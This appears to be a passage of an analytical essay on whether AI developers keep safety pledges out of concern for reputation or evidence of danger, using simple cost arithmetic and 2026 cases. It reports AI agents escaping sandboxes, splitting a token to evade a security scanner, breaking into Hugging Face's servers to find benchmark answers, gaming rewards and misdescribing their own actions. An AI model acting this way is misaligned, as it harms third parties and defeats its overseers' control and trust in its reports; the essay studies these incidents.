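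| Way to deter China | Officials, no further information | Officials, standing firm weakens capability | Scholars, no further information | Scholars, standing firm weakens capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional forces able to deny China a quick success | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Stronger alliances and partnerships | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| A nuclear deterrent | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
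| Standing firm in disputes with other countries | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Deeper economic and diplomatic ties with China | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Number of respondents | 38 | 30 | 92 | 86 |

Both officials and scholars ranked standing firm below conventional forces and alliances. Telling them that it would enhance America's reputation did not raise its average rank, which was 2.8 in both groups.

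The samples are too small to justify the post's claim that support for standing firm "plummets" when doing so weakens American forces. Assuming the ranks vary as much as random ranks would, chance alone would produce a drop this large about 15 percent of the time among the officials and about as often among the scholars. Pooling the two surveys reduces this to roughly 5 percent, so the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

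A ranking also shows only how respondents ordered the options, so someone who ranked standing firm fourth could still have thought it important. The surveys do have the advantage of predating the war, so respondents were not defending a position they had already taken on Iran. But the respondents were Americans guessing what would influence Chinese leaders, and American officials have guessed wrongly before about what foreign governments learn from American wars.

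## AI safety pledges as commitments

AI developers have also made public commitments that may become expensive to keep. A company that promised to hold back dangerous models could have such a model ready to sell while a rival prepares to release one just as capable. It might then keep its promise because it wants to protect its reputation, or because it has concluded from its own tests that the model is dangerous.

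### Three kinds of pledge

Some pledges are unconditional. In July 2023 seven American companies gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. These included *red-teaming* their models, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and protecting their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies also agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the scope was models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then available. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the best one its own maker had produced, so the commitments could also cover new models from companies that trailed the leaders.

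A *threshold pledge* is a promise to add safeguards or stop if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that point (text reproduced in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how they would do this.

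Other pledges lapse if competitors do not follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends measures for the whole industry in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It undertakes to stay in line with them only "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". The policy also lists plans that do not depend on rivals, such as maintaining its protections against the use of Claude to make chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also promises to match competitors' safeguards if these work better and cost about the same.

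The White House commitments have no end date. The companies said they intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Governments have so far regulated only some of those issues, so most of the commitments arguably still apply. But the administration that received them left office in January 2025, and PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would hold the companies to account. The UK government's page on the Seoul commitments records new signatories but no withdrawals.

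The current version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in July 2026. An earlier version contained a stronger pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

### When a developer should keep a pledge

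The rule for standing firm in a crisis needs only small changes. Let H be the harm that a developer expects to avoid by keeping its pledge, at whatever value it puts on that harm. Let R be the reputational loss it escapes, and D the cost of delay, including sales lost to rivals. It should keep the pledge if

H + R > D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has promised to wait three months for better safeguards. It thinks waiting lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and it values avoiding the disaster at 4,000 units, so the expected harm avoided by waiting (H) is 40. It would lose 60 units by waiting and 30 in reputation (R) by breaking the promise. H and R add up to 70, which is more than 60, so the developer waits. Without R, it would release the model. If new tests show that waiting lowers the chance by two points, H rises to 80 and the developer would wait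 even with no reputation at stake. If they show only half a point, H falls to 20 and the developer breaks the promise despite R, because H and R now add up to only 50.

Most victims of an AI disaster would be outside the company that caused it, so the harm to the company itself (H) may be far smaller than the total harm. The reputational cost of breaking a pledge (R) can make up part of the difference.

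Rivals affect H as well as D. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model during the three months, and that a second such model would add no further harm. Waiting then avoids only a quarter of the expected harm, so H falls from 40 to 10. Adding 30 for reputation brings the total to 40, which is no longer enough to justify the delay.

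The assumption that a second dangerous model adds no risk may be roughly right for misuse, since a criminal needs only one, but it is much less plausible for accidents, because each model can fail in its own way. The developer is also the one forecasting what its rivals will do, and a pessimistic forecast frees it from a burdensome promise.

### Who could punish a breach

R depends on what other people can see and what they would do about it.

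| Audience | How it could impose a loss | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign, speak out or refuse to join | Some internal tests and security practices |
| Customers | Buy from a rival | Products, published reports and public incidents |
| Investors | Sell shares or demand new management | Company filings, published reports and public incidents |
| Regulators | Investigate, fine or write stricter rules | Whatever the law requires or the developer shares |
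| Rivals | Abandon their own restraint | Releases, published reports and what former staff tell them |

Staff usually know the most about whether a developer is keeping its safety pledges. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy that gave employees more ways to ask about possible breaches of its safety framework and report suspected ones. An employee who goes public can inform every other audience. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

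Investors could encourage AI developers to keep their safety pledges or to break them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. An opinion piece in The Korea Times, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), argues that investors could become a stronger constituency for transparent safety practices. But shareholders also want profits. Sharma (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target. If staff and regulators would impose a loss of 40 for breaking a pledge, but investors would impose a loss of 15 for keeping it, R is only 25.

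Outsiders are gaining more access to some AI developers. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has given six external researchers the same access as employees to its internal systems and safety practices. These researchers could see breaches of safety pledges that customers and investors would miss, but a breach does the company little harm if the researchers cannot publish what they find.

### Where the comparison with crises fails

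Most research on crises concerns threats, whereas a safety pledge is a promise. A state may never have to carry out a credible threat. But a developer that pledges to hold back a dangerous model must still bear the losses from delaying it, however credible the pledge is. A credible pledge can reduce those losses for both the developer and a rival if the rival believes it and holds back too.

For an AI developer's safety pledge, the reputation that matters is mostly one for reliability. Evidence that states which back down face more challenges has little bearing on a developer that releases a model too early, because no adversary is waiting to exploit its weakness. The alliances before 1914, in which a record of reliability helped states find partners, are a better comparison. Even this comparison is loose, because an ally that feels betrayed can leave the alliance, while most of the people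 a safety pledge protects have no dealings with the developer that they could end.

Another difference is that the developer produces much of the evidence about whether its pledge applies. Khrushchev could not control what American photographs of his missiles in Cuba showed, but an AI developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous capability, and what to publish. If it tests badly, it may never find that a model has crossed a threshold, so its pledge to stop would never take effect.

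Even honest testers can find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company also writes and redacts its own risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, even includes Claude's review of one risk assessment. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest in Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

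A developer can also rewrite a pledge instead of breaking it. States sometimes reinterpret their commitments, as the western powers did when the Berlin Wall went up, but changing a treaty requires the other party's consent. Anthropic can change its safety policy alone, and it issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the changes were small, but some made the policy easier to meet. On 14 May 2025 it reduced the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to protect against. Eight days later it applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

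The Seoul commitments expressly allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Changing a commitment openly probably damages a company's reputation less than breaching it secretly. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that officially dropping a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later, and especially more than quietly changing the policy just before a release. But he also said, in a second post, that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

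In the invented example, the developer kept its promise because H and R added up to 70, more than the 60 it lost by delaying the release. If openly rewriting the pledge would damage its reputation only half as much as breaking it, the total falls to 40 + 15, or 55. That is less than 60, so the developer rewrites the pledge and releases the model. A threshold pledge that a company can rewrite therefore restrains it less than one would expect from the penalty for an outright breach. If observers punish late changes more than early ones, a developer that expects trouble also has a reason to rewrite early.

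Observers may disagree about whether rewriting a policy broke a commitment. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, so making it depend on competitors was a massive change. Anyone who had always assumed that Anthropic would not pause alone would have learned little from that change.

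### What the two motives predict

If reputation drives developers, they should keep their pledges more reliably when outsiders can check them. They should also act soon after bad publicity, even when they have learned nothing new about the danger. For example, four developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access. A company that cared only about reputation would have had more reason to provide that access after the report than before.

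If evidence of risk drives developers, we should expect them to act when their measurements change, whether or not they publish the results. A company might discover that an unreleased model can help people make a pathogen and delay it without telling anyone. We should also expect the company to guard its weights carefully, even if customers cannot see how well it does so, because a thief could run a stolen model without the company's safeguards.

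Either motive would lead companies to keep easy pledges, especially pledges to do what they already do. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reports that White House officials acknowledged in 2023 that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised. Their later compliance with those promises is weak evidence that the promises changed their behavior.

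It is also hard to tell from the public record when a company has acted on evidence of danger. If a company delays a model because of an unpublished test, outsiders may never hear of the model, the test or the delay. They are much more likely to hear about a company that changes course after a scandal, so a list of publicly known cases will make reputation look more important than it is. The two motives can also be hard to separate after an incident such as a model breaking into another company's computers, which creates both bad publicity and new evidence of danger.

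### How companies scored on the White House commitments

A study published in August 2025 scored the 16 companies that had by then signed the White House commitments. Its rubric divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company red-teamed its models internally or limited access to their weights. A company got a point for an indicator only if public evidence supported it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 363 of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. For indicators about a particular model, they used each company's flagship as of the end of 2024.

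The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30, and Apple did worst, with 4. The table gives the average for each commitment, with a rough judgement of how easily outsiders could check compliance.

| Commitment | Average score | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images or record their origin | 92% | Mostly, by examining the output |
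| Report publicly on models | 64% | Yes, since publishing is what the company promised |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Partly |
| Share information about risks | 53% | They can see who joined a forum, but not what members shared |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% | Partly |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only if the company describes the tests |
| Reward outsiders who report problems | 34% | Yes, since people must know about a reward to claim it |
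| Protect model weights | 23% | Hardly at all |

(The study's abstract gives 17 percent for protecting weights. The difference is exactly what the average would gain if one company, Palantir, received full marks instead of none.)

The scores seem at first to support the reputation account, because the two highest are for commitments that outsiders can check and the lowest is for one that they mostly cannot. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites this ranking as showing where companies were most and least committed.

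But the scores depend on what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets zero, the same as a company with no security. Companies met the indicators for public reporting 64 percent of the time. If they protected their weights equally often, but the study found public evidence in only 36 percent of those cases, the score would still be 23 percent. Such limited disclosure is plausible because describing security measures in detail can help attackers. The low score may therefore reflect secrecy, neglect or both.

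The score for watermarking is too high for a different reason. Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84 percent, still the highest score in the table.

Pledges to publish something are the fairest test, because a company that discloses nothing has broken them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Outsiders could check both equally easily, so visibility cannot explain the gap. A better explanation is that reporting a model's abilities also advertises it, while publishing safety tests takes work and may reveal something embarrassing. Visibility also does not seem to explain the scores for rewarding people who report problems, since half the companies scored zero even though outsiders could usually see whether a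 company offered rewards.

Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, although both groups had at least 15 months to comply before the scoring. Well-known developers may have more reputation to lose, but they also have more money for safety work, and they may have signed first because they already did much of what the commitments required.

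The study was fairly generous in one respect, because it gave companies credit for a step that matched a commitment even when they also did something that undermined that commitment. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse material harder to detect.

### Compliance with later frameworks

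The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was very easy to check, since it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had published one. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments had published none, including all three Chinese signatories. So 60 percent kept this public promise, compared with one developer in four that had given Britain early access to its models by April 2024. This difference fits the reputation account, but publishing a document also asks much less of a company than letting a government test an unreleased product. The numbers are too small to tell whether reputation or the lighter burden explains the difference.

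It is harder to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they did publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its word. Under the Seoul text, it should have been possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. The paper graded companies' promises rather than their conduct, and nobody seems to have published a 2026 study that scores conduct as the White House study did.

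Most evidence on whether companies comply with their frameworks comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several shortfalls in following its own policy. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. Outsiders would probably never have noticed, so a company worried only about punishment had little reason to disclose them. But Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk, and admitting small faults can earn a reputation for candour. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, making another delay less likely.

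Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals, though it says these are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as paying outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. Readers can check the date and the stated method, but the company itself judged how the method compared with paying outsiders.

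A better test of the evidence motive would compare the dates of a company's internal measurements with the dates of its decisions. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause on 30 November. The public learned of the pause that day, but a historian judging the motive would want to know what the company's tests had shown by the day it decided to stop, and whether anyone outside the company had seen the results.

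## What moved AI developers when their pledges were tested in 2026

Developers faced several such decisions in 2026. Enough dates are public to compare when a company had evidence of danger, when outsiders heard about it, and when the company acted.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's summary, the original policy tied the pause to a series of capability levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic announced the change the day it took effect and did not link it to any particular incident.

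Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests had become too ambiguous to make a strong case to other companies and governments, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the strictest protections. On the last point, it cited a RAND report, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

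In biology, for example, the tests had become ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

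This ambiguity made the old pledge more demanding. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had added the safeguards anyway. If it had treated the pause the same way, an unclear result could have obliged it to stop. PC Gamer reported that the company had ditched its defining safety promise, and such critics could say that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was about to constrain the company. Anthropic's account of the timing is similar, but it presents the change as candour. Anthropic says it wanted to revise the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and that it rejected defining the safeguards for those levels so weakly that it could easily comply.

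Neither reputation nor new evidence of risk explains the decision well. Anthropic could expect bad publicity from the change, and it did not claim its models had turned out safer than it had feared. What Anthropic stood to lose by pausing alone (D) explains the decision better, though Anthropic would add that a lone pause achieves little, which makes H small too. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, which somewhat reduced the trust it had to lose.

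### Pauses that outsiders learned about later

The best evidence that developers act on what they observe comes from pauses that nobody outside the company knew about. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model that could work on a task for very long periods. In one test they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its *sandbox*, the sealed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post to GitHub. In another case it split a login token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

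OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after access resumed. It did not date the pause, estimate its cost or mention any pledge that required it.

Publicity is very unlikely to have caused this pause. Other people working on the same task had seen the model's GitHub entry and copied its method, but they presumably did not know that the model had broken out of a sandbox to post the entry.

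Reputation may have affected when OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI published its account of the pause on the day it traced a break-in at another company to its own agents, and disclosed the break-in the next day. In that disclosure, it listed the account among its safety efforts. The account may have been ready for weeks, so the timing could be a coincidence.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports comparable decisions from earlier in the year. In February, the month it dropped its promise to pause, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned work. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than a tenth of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped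 developing most new features.

These decisions took a lot of engineering time when few outsiders were asking for them. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product and a competitor could use stolen weights. It described these steps on 31 August, just after admitting to incidents of its own, when it needed to show that it had taken safety seriously before they happened.

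One lapse lasted much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. When Anthropic wrote in February that this set of safeguards had proved feasible, some of its traffic had lacked them for nine months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report on 14 August, about four months after it had closed, so publicity did not force the repair. But a company can evidently fall short of its own safeguards for most of a year without harm to its reputation, because outsiders find out only when the company reports the lapse.

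### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were looking for its answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

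| Date | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| 5–8 July | Staff investigate an outage that the agents caused, rebuild the affected service and restart the tests | Nothing |
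| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to stop test runs, and they trace the break-in to OpenAI's agents | |
| 21 July | | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces that it paused some training |

This is weaker evidence for reputation than it first appears. Some OpenAI staff had evidence of trouble for seven weeks while testing continued, and the company took drastic measures within days of Hugging Face's announcement. But OpenAI began stopping test runs after its own alarm went off, before it had linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials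 and heard that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI says it did not act earlier because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, the evidence never reached the people who could have weighed it and decided whether to carry on. A critic could reply that a company chooses how hard to look for such warnings. The on-call staff did, however, receive the June alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff still decided that the test need not stop.

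OpenAI responded in July and August by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using online tools in its research systems until it had checked each type of work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

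OpenAI announced the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause was probably already over. A company that paused mainly to win public approval would have had reason to announce it at the start.

Even so, these dates don't show which motive moved OpenAI. The agents had attacked OpenAI too, gaining administrator access to part of its cloud systems and reading 956 stored secrets. A company that cared nothing for its reputation or for Hugging Face would still have wanted to stop that. Independent reviewers can't settle the question either, because OpenAI asked the two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That left out May and June, when some staff had warnings and nobody outside the company was watching.

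### Anthropic checks its own tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems, the earliest in April, and reported them on 30 July. It then paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

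Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. He also complained that it had withheld the logs outsiders would need to check its claims.

Anthropic concedes part of this. It says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation and that its security work in the spring had missed tests run by other organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. But it also blames the test setup. An outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, while Claude's instructions stated that it had none, so the model may not have treated the systems it found as real. Anthropic says it is working with METR on an independent review.

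So publicity about a rival prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic acted on the evidence it found. But OpenAI's disclosure also showed every developer that agents could break out of a test unnoticed, so a company concerned only with safety should have checked its transcripts that week too. Anthropic's earlier neglect is harder to excuse, since before July it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over.

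Anthropic's public statements don't fit a simple account based on reputation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet by the end of the month, it had paused its riskier training for several weeks and restarted most of it. The pause had therefore probably begun by the time Anthropic said it need not slow down. Anthropic may have meant only that its overall progress did not need to slow. But if it had paused to look careful, it would very likely have mentioned the pause.

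### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's main threshold pledge is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under the framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

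Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to a threshold pledge working as intended. The internal tests came first, the public did not know the results, and OpenAI acted within about a day, on a possibility and without waiting for proof.

Reputation probably helped as well. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had begun a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely. OpenAI also gave the news first to a reporter, whose article was *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so it was clearly thinking about how the announcement would be received. The same test results might have led to a weaker response a year earlier, but there is no such case to compare.

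The restrictions did not delay the release for long; it began 27 days after the first announcement. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of testers.

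OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. It argued in part that Astra was its "most aligned model to date". A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, suggests otherwise. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, both without their usual protections.

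| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a simulated attack, outside its instructions, through software that others rely on | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra behaved better than Sol in the first test and worse in the second. Both results may be right, because the tests measured different behaviour, and AISI noted that Astra may have been influenced by suspecting it was in a simulation. But the public had seen only OpenAI's result before the release, as AISI's figures came out in late September.

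### A second halt and a cancelled release

In September an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the training run and paused training, testing and other work involving tools for its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

News agencies disagree about what prompted the wider pause. Press Trust of India linked it to this agent's escape on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI disclosed those incidents hours before the pause. If Press Trust of India is right, OpenAI responded to new evidence within days. If the Associated Press is right, OpenAI acted as soon as older incidents became public, which suggests concern for its reputation, unless it had only just discovered the incidents.

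On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes misdescribed what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". No pledge with a specific threshold seems to have required the decision.

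OpenAI seems to have responded to evidence, since it acted on unpublished results and held back a model that was better at finishing difficult tasks. But ordinary quality control would also have been a reason to hold it back, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by holding back the update than if it had had nothing new to sell. And after a bad summer, another incident involving a released model could have been especially damaging to its reputation.

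OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, is even harder to interpret. An experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database. In a July update to its first public account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) had said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly, so the delay can be judged against that promise.

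OpenAI may have put off telling Australia to avoid embarrassment, or because its investigators needed time to work out what the model had reached, as OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past actions. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know when someone at OpenAI first recognised the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in within about a day of discovering it, but it had little to gain from silence because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

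### Competition between developers

Anthropic's February policy presents competition mainly as a reason for a company not to pause alone. During the summer, competition also seems to have encouraged caution. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while both were reportedly preparing to go public, and that they appeared to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety. Anthropic had hoped for something like this when it wrote its first policy in 2023. It called the idea a "race to the top", in which a developer that adopts better safeguards pressures others to follow.

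On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

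OpenAI had clear reasons to agree to let in evaluators. Doing so was far less of a burden than stopping a training run, and refusing would have looked bad so soon after the Hugging Face incident. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of how worried OpenAI was about its models, though it could still matter later if the evaluators are free to publish what they see.

Amodei's other two proposals depend on other companies and governments. Anthropic had written in August that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. "Lawful" matters because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A sceptic could point out that the leading developers would benefit from a slower race because others would find it harder to catch up.

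Coordination could nonetheless make safety pledges much easier to keep. In the earlier invented example, a 75 percent chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model made waiting not worthwhile. Suppose an agreement lowers that chance to 25 percent. H then rises from 10 to 30, and D falls from 60 to 45 because the developer loses fewer sales by waiting. Its reputation is worth no more than before, so R stays at 30. H and R now add up to 60, which is more than D, so the developer waits even though its own tests have found nothing new.

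### What the law adds

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on reputation. It came too late to explain the summer's pauses or the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, unless the companies were already trying to make a good impression during the negotiations.

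Illinois law will require audits from 2028. The requirement cannot have directly caused what developers did in 2026, though some may have started preparing for it. Its effect will depend heavily on what auditors compare a company's conduct with. If they use the company's own safety policy, a developer that expects to fail can loosen the policy before the audit. Laws in California and New York that require developers to publish safety frameworks could also tempt them to keep those frameworks vague, because vague ones are easier to follow.

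Investigations may reveal more in the short run. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show who knew about the agents' message board in May and June, what they thought it meant, and whether anyone argued for stopping the tests before the attack on Hugging Face.
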